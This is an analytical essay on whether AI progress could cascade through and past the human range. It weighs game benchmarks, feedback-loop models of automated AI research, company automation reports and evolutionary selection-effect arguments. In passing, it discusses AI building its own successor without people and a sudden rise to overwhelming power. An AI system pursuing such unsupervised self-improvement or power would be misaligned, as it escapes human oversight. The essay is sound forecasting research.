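Yudkowsky once argued that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a human. All human brains have nearly the same design, so he expected AI to cross the whole human range very quickly. If he was right, an AI might overtake everyone shortly after people noticed it was as capable as an average person.

AI Impacts timed how long computers took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. Go took more than 30 years (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). Draughts took about 38 years, and it was another 13 before a program could play perfectly (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020). StarCraft, a video game in which players build armies and fight battles, took about 21 years (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross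 the human range in StarCraft*, 2020).

The exception is a test called ImageNet, in which a program looks at a photograph and gets five guesses at what it shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that programs took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to the level of a trained one.

| Task | From beginner to the best human level | Time taken |
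|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957–2006 | about 49 years |
| Draughts | about 1956–1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | before 1987–2017 | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998–2019 | about 21 years |
| ImageNet | 2012–2015 | 3 years |

These figures count strongly against the idea that AI always moves quickly through the human range. But the ImageNet figure rests on very little human data. The beginner level comes from five people, all researchers or their friends, whose median accuracy was 81 per cent. The top level is the 5.1 per cent error rate of the better of two people who had studied the categories. Nobody trains for years to become a world champion at ImageNet, and the human range might have looked wider if people did.

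In his online conversation with Ngo about the Go results, Yudkowsky accepted that the range was a little wider than he had thought, because AlphaGo and its successors took a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone. But he thought AI was crossing such ranges faster over time, and pointed out that Go had taken less time than chess.

The table only weakly supports this. The figure for Go is a minimum, because programs had already passed beginners by 1987 and nobody knows how much earlier they did so. StarCraft came out in 1998 and a program had mastered it by 2019, so that could not have taken more than 21 years. Draughts also took less time than chess, even though programs mastered it first.

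The time needed to cross the human range also depends on whether we count the research or only the program's training. Go programmers needed more than 30 years to cross it, but AlphaGo Zero did so in a few days. The long delay was in finding the right method, which a program could then apply quickly. The 30-year figure is the better guide to AI progress if human researchers have to discover every improvement, but the figure of a few days is better if one method can take a general system from below human level to above it without further human ideas.

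AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* objects to drawing any conclusions from the similarity of human brains. Harmful mutations constantly appear in the human population, and some impair thinking. A broken part can make a machine much worse even if the machine was hard to design and a random new part would not improve it. Similarly, small differences between brains could have large effects on ability even if the best brain is very hard to improve. This weakens one argument for a steep slope, but it is not evidence that the slope is shallow.

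#### Language models in the human range

Board games may be a poor guide to general intelligence, and language models are a more direct test. In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein. He added that AI had still spent less than 7 per cent of its 75-year history, or about five years, in this range.

Part of the reason may be how companies train these models. A language model first learns to predict text that people have written. The internet contains so much ordinary human writing that a single training run can take a model from random output to fluent writing. There is much less writing by geniuses, and none by anyone smarter than the best humans, so further progress needs other methods. AlphaGo Zero never had this problem, because it could always produce games a little better than the ones it had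 learned from.

If this explanation is right, the years language models have spent near human level are weak evidence about a general system that could create its own training material. But the explanation depends on a method that nobody had demonstrated for general intelligence when AlphaGo Zero appeared. People who expect gradual progress can reply that new methods usually start out weak and that developers would combine them with the old ones.

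Another explanation is that knowledge can make up for weaker reasoning. A model that has read millions of worked examples may solve a problem by recognising it, where a person would have to think it through. More training then steadily adds new abilities without changing the model's reasoning much. In that case, a model could match experts on many tests and still be poor evidence of what happens when a mind that reasons as well as an expert gets slightly better.

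Language models' abilities are also very uneven, so there may be no single moment when one passes human level. A model can know more than any scholar and still make mistakes that a child would avoid. In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky thought it would be strange if AI systems could hold humanlike conversations and run their own companies for a long time without becoming good at science. Such a long period would count against his view, while a rapid move from those abilities to being good at science would support it.

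### When the jump is in the test

Researchers measure general ability with sets of problems. Scores on these can jump even when the system is improving steadily, because a score rises fastest when the system's ability is close to the difficulty of most of the problems.

Suppose that problems have Elo ratings as players do, and a system "wins" by solving them. One test consists entirely of problems rated 3,000. Another has problems spread evenly from 1,800 to 4,200. As the system improves by equal steps, its scores are:

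| Rating of the system | All problems rated 3,000 | Problems rated 1,800 to 4,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 3% | 25% |
| 2,800 | 24% | 42% |
| 3,200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3,600 | 97% | 75% |

The system seems to jump from hopeless to nearly perfect on the first test, but improves at a nearly constant rate on the second. Tests that experts find hard are often more like the first, because their designers deliberately leave out easy problems. On such a test, a new system that raises the score from 24 to 76 per cent may have improved by the same amount as the one before it.

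The same test can later hide an acceleration, because a system that scores 97 per cent can gain only three more points, however much it improves. On ImageNet, the best error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 15.3 per cent in 2012 and about 4.5 per cent in 2015. Programs continued to improve, but more slowly. So little error was left to remove that we cannot tell from the slower gains whether image recognition itself had become harder to improve above human level.

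METR's time horizon, the length of task a system completes half the time, partly avoids this problem because task length has no fixed upper limit. As of 2025, time horizons had grown at least as fast after GPT-4 as before it, which counts against the view that language models had stalled near human level.

But the measure works only if the test includes tasks long enough for the system to fail. Suppose the longest tasks take people eight hours and a new system completes 80 per cent of them. Its horizon must be longer than eight hours, but we can't tell from the test whether it is 12 hours or 40. The estimate depends on how METR extends its curve beyond the longest task. A few lucky successes on the longest tasks could also look like a large improvement. Estimates are therefore least reliable for the most capable systems, where a cascade would matter most.

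Results also depend on the tools and computing power a system has during the test. Jones found that a Hex program could make up for less training by searching longer before each move. A language model can also do better with more time to reason or better software to keep track of its work. The same model may therefore get different scores in different setups.

Better software around a model helps anyone who uses it, and a small change to that software could be part of a cascade. But testers need to keep the setup the same to find out whether the model itself has improved faster. The strongest sign of a cascade would be a series of systems whose gains grew at the same time on several tests of different difficulty, all with the same tools and computing power.

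## Is AI research already speeding itself up enough to cascade?

AlphaGo Zero could not change its own learning method or enlarge its own network. Language models now help people do both, so economists and AI companies have begun to measure the feedback loop in AI research. The use of AI to build AI does not by itself show that gains will cascade, since engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without a runaway. Based on the best public figures, the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, but the figures are so rough that changing one estimate can reverse the conclusion.

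### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

Cunningham and colleagues call AI progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it would keep getting faster even after the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their condition for this is based on a feedback loop. Research makes algorithms more efficient, so a company can train an equally good system with less computing power, or a more capable one with the same amount. The more capable system then adds to the research effort.

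Each stage has an elasticity, and the loop sustains itself if

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. In the growth equation, it equals λ/β, so it is high when extra researchers help a lot and low when ideas quickly get harder to find. The other two factors are how much research effort increases when AI capability rises, and how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. Capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Because the factors multiply, a very low value for any one of them stops the loop, even if the others are high.

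Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The computing power needed to train a system to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds each year, which means efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Staff numbers at the leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year. The two growth rates are roughly equal, so the estimated return is about 1.

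To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they use the relation between a model's score and the computing power used to train it. Multiplying the computing power by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the score, so each doubling adds about 4.5. They assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises the score as much as doubling the computing power.

With values of 1 and 6.5, the product passes 1 only if each extra point of capability raises research effort by more than about 15 per cent (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would, by itself, have to let Anthropic get about 15 per cent more research done.

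Nobody has measured that directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside the coding tool Claude Code. Studies at that time had not established that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain from using Claude at about fourfold. Spread evenly over 16 points, that gain is about 9 per cent per point, which makes the product about 0.6.

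This product corresponds to the multiplication factor k. If a company permanently raises its research effort by 10 per cent, its algorithms eventually become about 10 per cent more efficient than they would have been. That adds 0.6 points to its systems, which raises research effort by a further 5 or 6 per cent. The next round adds about 3 per cent, and all the rounds together add up to roughly 25 per cent. If each point raised research effort by 15 per cent, every round would be as large as the one before.

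### One estimate can change the answer

The table shows what happens to the product when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Product |
|---|---|
| The calibration of Cunningham and colleagues | about 0.6 |
| AI made researchers twice as productive, not four times | 0.3 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, which is a third of research spending | 0.2 |
| A tenth of research spending is growing 100-fold every six months | 0.3 |
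| Algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three times | 1.2 |

The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also comes from the system card of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. For the product to reach 1, the 16 points would have had to make researchers nearly 12 times as productive.

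Experiments also need computing power, so researchers' output is only part of the research effort. If salaries are a third of research spending, as one estimate of the cost of training models suggests, quadrupling researchers' output raises the total effort by only about 60 per cent.

Companies do not publish how they divide their research spending, and the split could greatly change the estimated return on research effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If even a tenth of research spending were growing that fast, research effort would be rising much faster than threefold a year, and the return on it would be below 1.

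The last row of the table supports the opposite conclusion. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve, counting every stage of building a model, range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. The tenfold figure by itself would put the loop above the threshold.

Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think that research now gains more from each point than it used to, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the last eight made up the rest of the fourfold gain, the product for the last eight would be about 0.8, even though the average would still be 0.6. Because of this possible rise, they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

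### How much research does the next doubling take?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a later stage of the same process, in which AI can already do every task in AI research. Every gain in software efficiency would then enlarge the research workforce in proportion. If research needs only labour, whether this feedback loop accelerates depends entirely on the return to research.

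They express this return as the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. At a value of 1, each doubling of the software takes twice as much research as the one before, and twice as many AI researchers finish it in the same time. Above 1, the doublings come faster and faster. Their estimates come from several fields of computing:

| Field | Software doublings per doubling of research |
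|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Of these fields, Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition, but the range for it is 0.8 to 2.4. They get the figure for algorithms in general from a quick calculation, dividing a typical improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of American programmers and computing graduates.

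They then raise the estimate because these figures mostly leave out both new abilities and the improvements developers add after the main stage of training. Each omission might double the return, so their best guess becomes 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and the imagined AI researchers would not. Both adjustments are judgment calls, and the final range lies evenly on either side of the threshold.

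A return below 1 would fail the test for self-sustaining acceleration, but progress could still be fast at first. In an example from Forethought, the return is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month, and each later one takes 35 per cent longer than the last. AI software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress becomes much slower.

### Cheaper researchers or more capable ones

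Both calculations treat research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that some number of first-year computing students would then be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore requires two kinds of progress.

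For AI research to keep accelerating itself, AI has to learn to do a growing share of research tasks and need less compute for the tasks it can already do, and both kinds of progress have to outpace the rising difficulty of research. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people eventually limit the pace of research. Learning new tasks without becoming more efficient means the same chips have to cover more and more work, so they can't run any more AI researchers than before.

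Tadepalli estimates that a given amount of computing power can do about 2.5 times as much work running AI as it did the year before, while research staff grows about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

To estimate the share of research tasks that AI automates, Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizon with the lengths of METR's test tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research that still needs people. If people did half of the work at first, they would do 20 per cent after one doubling and 8 per cent after two. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the horizon's growth to better software and counts only that part, because computing power would stay fixed in this kind of explosion. The ratio is still 3.45, well above the threshold.

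The uncertainty is much larger than the margin on the first ratio. In 200,000 random draws from the plausible values, the cost of running AI fell fast enough in 56 per cent and AI took over tasks fast enough in 85 per cent, but both happened in only 49 per cent. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The 49 per cent figure depends heavily on how fast the cost of running AI really falls. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for cost decline produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

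This result is compatible with the lower figure of about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength since early 2025, with people doing much of the work. Tadepalli's condition describes where the process eventually leads if each kind of progress keeps responding to research as it has in the past. A loop could be below the threshold today and pass it later as people's share of the work shrinks.

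The model is also of little use for judging whether gains would cascade just above human level. If an AI became better than any human at choosing which research to pursue, Tadepalli would count that only as a cheaper way to do the same task. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgment about research, which many people who expect a cascade have in mind. It also leaves out the computing power that experiments require.

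### Can more thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers use a lot of computing power to test ideas. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. If AI multiplies the amount of thinking but the number of chips stays the same, researchers may have more ideas than they can test.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In the table, thinking and computing power start out equally important, and AI then multiplies only the amount of thinking.

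| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |

The gain keeps growing above 1 but has a ceiling below 1, however many AI researchers a company runs. At 0.5, for example, the effort can at most double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes. Their estimate was 2.58, which would leave room for a software explosion.

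Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that progress depends on experiments close in size to the newest models. Computing power got cheaper, but the models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive. The estimate fell to about zero, meaning extra thinking would achieve nothing without more experiments. A software explosion would then require each proportional improvement in algorithms to make the next one easier to find. They consider this implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to set off an explosion.

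The data are too limited to show which of these answers is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power used for research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of experiments near the frontier constant, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" because of it. The first estimate is also fragile, since pricing computing power differently lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

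Forethought suggests several ways around a shortage of chips. AI researchers could catch errors before starting an experiment, stop it once the result is clear, and work on things that need little computing power, such as the software around a model. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can also run more experiments the size of GPT-3.

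This last argument works only if experiments can stay the size of GPT-3. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms don't increase the number of full-sized training runs that a fixed set of chips can perform. The dispute is therefore about how much researchers can learn from small models about much larger ones.

Past progress suggests that algorithmic improvements help more when training uses more computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and computing power. If both are 100, capability is 10,000, and doubling efficiency to 200 adds nothing until computing power also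 increases.

But researchers may have developed algorithms for large models because they expected to have more chips every year. Given a fixed supply, they might look for algorithms that use it better and find many that nobody had wanted before. Nobody can test this while computing power keeps growing so quickly.

A company can also escape the bottleneck by buying more chips with the money its better systems earn. Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to include this wider loop, which could push progress over the threshold even if software alone fell short. They have not yet quantified this loop, and they expect it to be slower than the software loop.

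### What the companies report

Most of the direct evidence on whether AI is accelerating AI research comes from the companies building it. Public tests can show that AI is getting better at research tasks. In one test of reproducing research results, the success rate rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges, such tests do not measure how much AI speeds up its own development.

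Two of Anthropic's figures come closer to that. Its engineers each added roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better in 50 per cent of cases, and Claude Mythos Preview did better in 64 per cent in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues count the second result as evidence of an acceleration. The line count is harder to interpret, because AI can write long programs that contribute little to research.

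According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company calls this a case of Amdahl's law, the principle that when one part of a process gets faster, the slowest remaining part limits the overall pace.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is automated. According to Tadepalli, the company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had taken it over. Anthropic says that Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, still under human supervision.

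That is a very fast rise, but it does not translate directly into faster progress. Even if people had spent no time on the 26 per cent of work that Claude led, the other 74 per cent would have limited the speed-up to a factor of about 1.35. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with other work, or lower, because people still supervise what it does. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI, as we would expect from this arithmetic.

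The index is also hard to check because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only total shares, not the tasks or their individual ratings. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised the more basic objection that AI changes which work a company does. If Claude makes it easy to run hundreds of minor checks that nobody used to run, its share of the work goes up even if the important results arrive no sooner.

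OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours still needed human help. The system helps with research, but meeting OpenAI's definition doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive.

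*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. It warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Companies could improve this evidence considerably by releasing more data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI, and how fast their algorithms are improving. They also want experiments that randomly assign research teams different amounts of computing power.

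### Tests from outside

AI looks less capable of working alone in independent tests. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a similar result.

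Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and newer models may do better. But the test measures whether an expert would accept the finished work, which a count of automated tasks can miss. An agent that completes every step of a project but fails this test adds much less to the research effort than its share of the labour suggests.

METR tested what happens when AI agents get more money to spend on a research problem. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many people had already worked on. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the lower branches but cannot reach the higher ones.

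The curve comes from a single run on one narrow problem, so it can't establish how quickly AI research in general runs out of easy gains. But it shows why a company should not expect a thousand times as many agents to make a thousand times as many discoveries. More capable agents might still find improvements that weaker ones can't, so making agents better could help a lot even where adding more of them helps little.

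Systems built to improve themselves without human help have so far levelled off too. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews programs that revise their own answers, instructions or supporting code. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, stops improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. The more ambitious Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites parts of its own code, still relies on outside tests to identify which changes help.

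Zhang and colleagues think a threshold may separate these systems from ones whose gains would build on each other. They borrow the idea from von Neumann, who argued that machines below a critical size could build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could build more complex ones. They suggest that the ability AI systems lack is introspection, by which they mean simulating one's own workings well enough to know what to change. This is a hypothesis, and they have no measure of how far current systems are from the threshold. Most of these programs also change only a small part of a system, so their failure to keep improving is weak evidence that a company's whole research process, which can train new models and run new experiments, would stall too.

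### Forecasts from inside and outside the field

Some of the people closest to the work expect the loop to become much stronger soon. According to the magazine Exame, a September 2026 paper says that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Its many authors include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In May 2026, Clark estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028.

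Earlier forecasts from a wider group were more cautious. In a METR study from August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave it 8 per cent.

The forecasts are about different things, so they may disagree less than they seem to. An AI that can build its own successor has automated AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues stress that automation is not enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. For example, if AI researchers were as good as human ones and cost as much, replacing people with them would not speed anything up.

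### What could change above human level

All of these measurements come from systems whose research ability is near the human range, working in companies where people still choose the questions and judge the results. Each factor in the condition could be quite different for systems a few levels more capable.

The return to research could fall as the easier improvements run out, or rise if a better mind finds a new approach to AI that human researchers missed. We can't tell which is more likely from estimates based on human researchers' work, because those estimates cover only the improvements that people found.

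Gains in AI capability might suddenly start to speed up research much more once AI no longer has to wait for people to review its work. The same might happen if a system became much better than any person at choosing experiments, since it could then learn more from the same chips. But if progress depends on large experiments, making an AI researcher smarter would help less and less.

How much efficiency gains improve capability depends on which capability we mean. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest where results are easy to check. If so, the loop could accelerate in those skills while broader abilities, including the judgment that major discoveries require, improve more slowly for lack of suitable data.

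Because the three factors multiply, modest changes in them could change the outcome. If each rose by a quarter from its current estimate, the product would go from about 0.6 to above 1, and if each fell by a quarter, it would drop to about 0.25.

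## How much can so few cases tell us?

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky acknowledged the limits of his evidence from the leap from apes to humans, describing it as "a sample size of one, and an optimization process very different from human thought". More cases from biology would enlarge the sample, but they would still be products of natural selection rather than human design.

### Counting the attempts

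A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how little one case tells us. We treat each past step in the evolution of brains as a trial that either started a cascade or didn't, and assume that every step had the same unknown chance, p, of starting one. Before looking at any evidence, we treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior.

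If one cascade occurred in n steps, the chance that the next three steps all fail to start one is then

n/(n + 2) × (n + 1)/(n + 3) × (n + 2)/(n + 4)

With ten steps this is 10/12 × 11/13 × 12/14, or about 60 per cent, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of at least one cascade. Other ways of counting give very different answers:

| Past steps, one of which started a cascade | Chance of at least one cascade in the next three steps |
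|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 24% |

Every row covers the same history, and nothing in nature marks where one step ends and the next begins. Treating the change from ape to human as a single event gives 90 per cent. A scale of intelligence Yudkowsky once described, running from bacterium through spider, lizard, mouse and chimpanzee to human, has five steps and gives 58 per cent. Counting every lasting change in the brain might produce 200 steps, which gives 3 per cent.

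The number of successes is also disputable. Yudkowsky guessed that our ancestors' skill at modelling one another led them to model themselves better, which supported recursion (putting one thought inside another), and that recursion made language possible. In his guess, which he ended with "or something", language then led to politics, politics rewarded outwitting others, and people began choosing witty mates. This could count as one cascade or as six successful steps. If four earlier steps led to no further steps and these six each led to another, the chance for the next three rises back to 90 per cent.

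Counting the six separately is dubious because the steps of a cascade are not independent trials. The whole calculation also assumes that p never changes, but people who expect a cascade believe it does.

The starting assumption matters too. A uniform prior gives a 75 per cent chance of a cascade in three steps before we consider any evidence. Suppose a sceptic starts out as doubtful as someone who has already seen 98 steps without a cascade. The sceptic's estimate would be 6 per cent after seeing one cascade in one step, and 5 per cent after seeing one in ten. How we count the steps barely changes the estimate, because a single case cannot outweigh such strong doubt.

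Even people who agree on ten steps and a uniform prior learn little about p. It has a 90 per cent probability of lying between about 3 and 36 per cent, so the chance of a cascade in the next three steps could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 75 per cent.

### Observers always descend from a success

The human case is also subject to an observation selection effect, as Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Observers will always find that intelligent life arose on their planet, however hard it is for intelligence to evolve. If it arises on only one planet in a million, everybody who wonders about it lives on one of those planets. Some writers had overlooked this effect when they argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, clever engineers should be able to produce it too.

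One response is to leave the human cascade out of the count, since we would have seen it whatever the value of p. Ten steps with one cascade then become nine steps with none, and the chance of a cascade in the next three steps falls from 40 to 23 per cent. With twenty steps, it falls from 24 to 13 per cent. If the change from ape to human was a single step, no evidence remains, and the chance returns to the 75 per cent we assumed at the start.

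This correction probably goes too far, because we also know when the cascade came. Imagine many planets where brains evolve through at most ten steps and stop at the first cascade. If p were high, most observers would find that their cascade came in the first few steps. Ours came at the tenth, which favours a low p, but less strongly than nine failures alone would. The chance of a cascade in the next three steps is then 30 per cent. If there were no limit on the number of steps, every planet would eventually have a cascade, and the chance would return to 40 per cent.

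Philosophers also disagree about whether our existence is itself evidence that observers are common. According to the self-indication assumption, we should favour theories on which more observers exist. A higher p means more observers, so the human success counts as full evidence and the answer is again 40 per cent. Awkwardly, though, the assumption also requires anyone who gives even a small chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it.

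For ten steps, the answer ranges from 23 to 40 per cent depending on how we treat the selection effect. Counting the steps differently gives a much wider range, from 24 to 90 per cent.

#### Was the last stretch a fluke?

Perhaps apes almost never evolve into anything like humans, and we see the one case where they did because of a selection effect. The timing of evolution is some evidence against this.

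Yudkowsky illustrates the reasoning, which he takes from Shulman and Bostrom, with lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks. Each lock takes ten hours on average, or even a hundred, so nearly all of them fail. Among the lucky few who succeed, a hundred-hour lock takes no longer on average than a ten-hour lock, because anyone who spent too long on one lock ran out of time.

A simpler example shows why. Suppose lock A takes between 0 and 200 hours to open and lock B between 0 and 20, with every time in each range equally likely. The chance that A takes between 1.5 and 1.6 hours and B between 0.4 and 0.5 is one in 400,000. Swapping the two times gives the same chance. So among people who opened both locks in about two hours total, A took no longer than B on average, even though A is ten times as hard.

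If evolution had to get through several very improbable steps, those steps should be spread roughly evenly across Earth's history. Suppose five such steps fell at random within five billion years. The chance that a particular one came within seven million years of the step before it is 0.7 per cent. Seven million years is about the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky concludes that the stretch from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short to plausibly be one of these improbable steps. The origin of life and the first many-celled organisms are better candidates.

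This makes it less likely that the human leap was an extreme fluke. But a step counts as "hard" here only if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. A step that would take a typical ape lineage 50 million years counts as easy, even though most ape lineages would die out before taking it. The argument also isn't evidence for or against another leap just above human intelligence.

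Steps that are hard for evolution may also be easy for engineers. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which evolution has produced only a handful of times because half a wheel is of little use to an animal. An engineer can imagine the finished design. This makes the trial count weaker evidence, because some of the steps at which evolution started no cascade might have started one for an engineer.

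### Crows, octopuses and dolphins

Other clever animals might enlarge the sample. The last common ancestor of octopuses, crows and elephants probably resembled a flatworm, so much of their intelligence evolved separately. In slides published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Carl Shulman treats this as a sign that intelligence like theirs evolves fairly easily from such an ancestor. These animals are better evidence than our own lineage, which had to evolve intelligence for us to be here to study it, however unlikely that was.

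The slides offer three ways to read this. Human-level intelligence may also evolve fairly easily. There may instead be a hard step between the intelligence of crows, octopuses or chimpanzees and that of humans. Or the common ancestor may already have had a nervous system that evolution could easily extend, which our planet was lucky to get. In that last case, the later lineages are not really independent, because they all inherited that nervous system.

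Corvids (the crow family), octopuses and dolphins count as several successes when we ask whether brains can improve a long way without extraordinary luck, but as failures when we ask whether improvements cascade into science and technology. Adding them to the sample doesn't solve the problem of how to count steps. If each adds one failed step to our ten, the chance of a cascade in the next three steps falls from 40 to 33 per cent. If each adds ten, it falls to 13 per cent.

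It is also unclear whether these lineages failed because of their minds. An octopus usually lives only a year or two and does not raise its young, so it has little chance to pass on what it learns. A dolphin has no hands and cannot light a fire under water. An AI system would not have either of these problems.

Selection may bias even the evidence from species that never developed an advanced civilisation. If crows had developed one ten million years ago, they might have changed the world so much that humans never evolved. The first species to make such a leap should therefore expect to find no other species that has made it, even on a planet where several were close.

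### Patterns or mechanisms?

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about how to reason when there are too few cases to draw conclusions by counting them. In 2008 Hanson estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-built AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 per cent.

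To raise a claim's probability from 1 to 10 per cent, evidence must be 11 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Suppose the human leap was twice as likely in a world where AI can take off suddenly as in one where it can't. Hanson's 1 per cent would then become 2 per cent, and he would need four independent observations of that strength to exceed 10 per cent. Only one was available, so the argument was bound to be about method.

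#### Hanson's case for tested ideas

Hanson thinks we should rely on abstractions that have worked in many other cases. An abstraction is a description that leaves out details. To work out how hard a hammer hits, we need its length and the weight of its head but can ignore its colour, which would matter if we were deciding whether it would look good on a wall. People learn which details matter by using an abstraction repeatedly and seeing where it goes wrong.

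He therefore advises testing new ideas "near", where we know a lot, before applying them "far", where we know little. He says it is too easy to invent a theory that explains a single remote event. He takes his own abstractions mainly from the economics of growth, where thousands of researchers have tried them out over decades. In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, he says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they use untested abstractions. He suggests checking whether an abstraction fits examples and agrees with other abstractions about the same subject.

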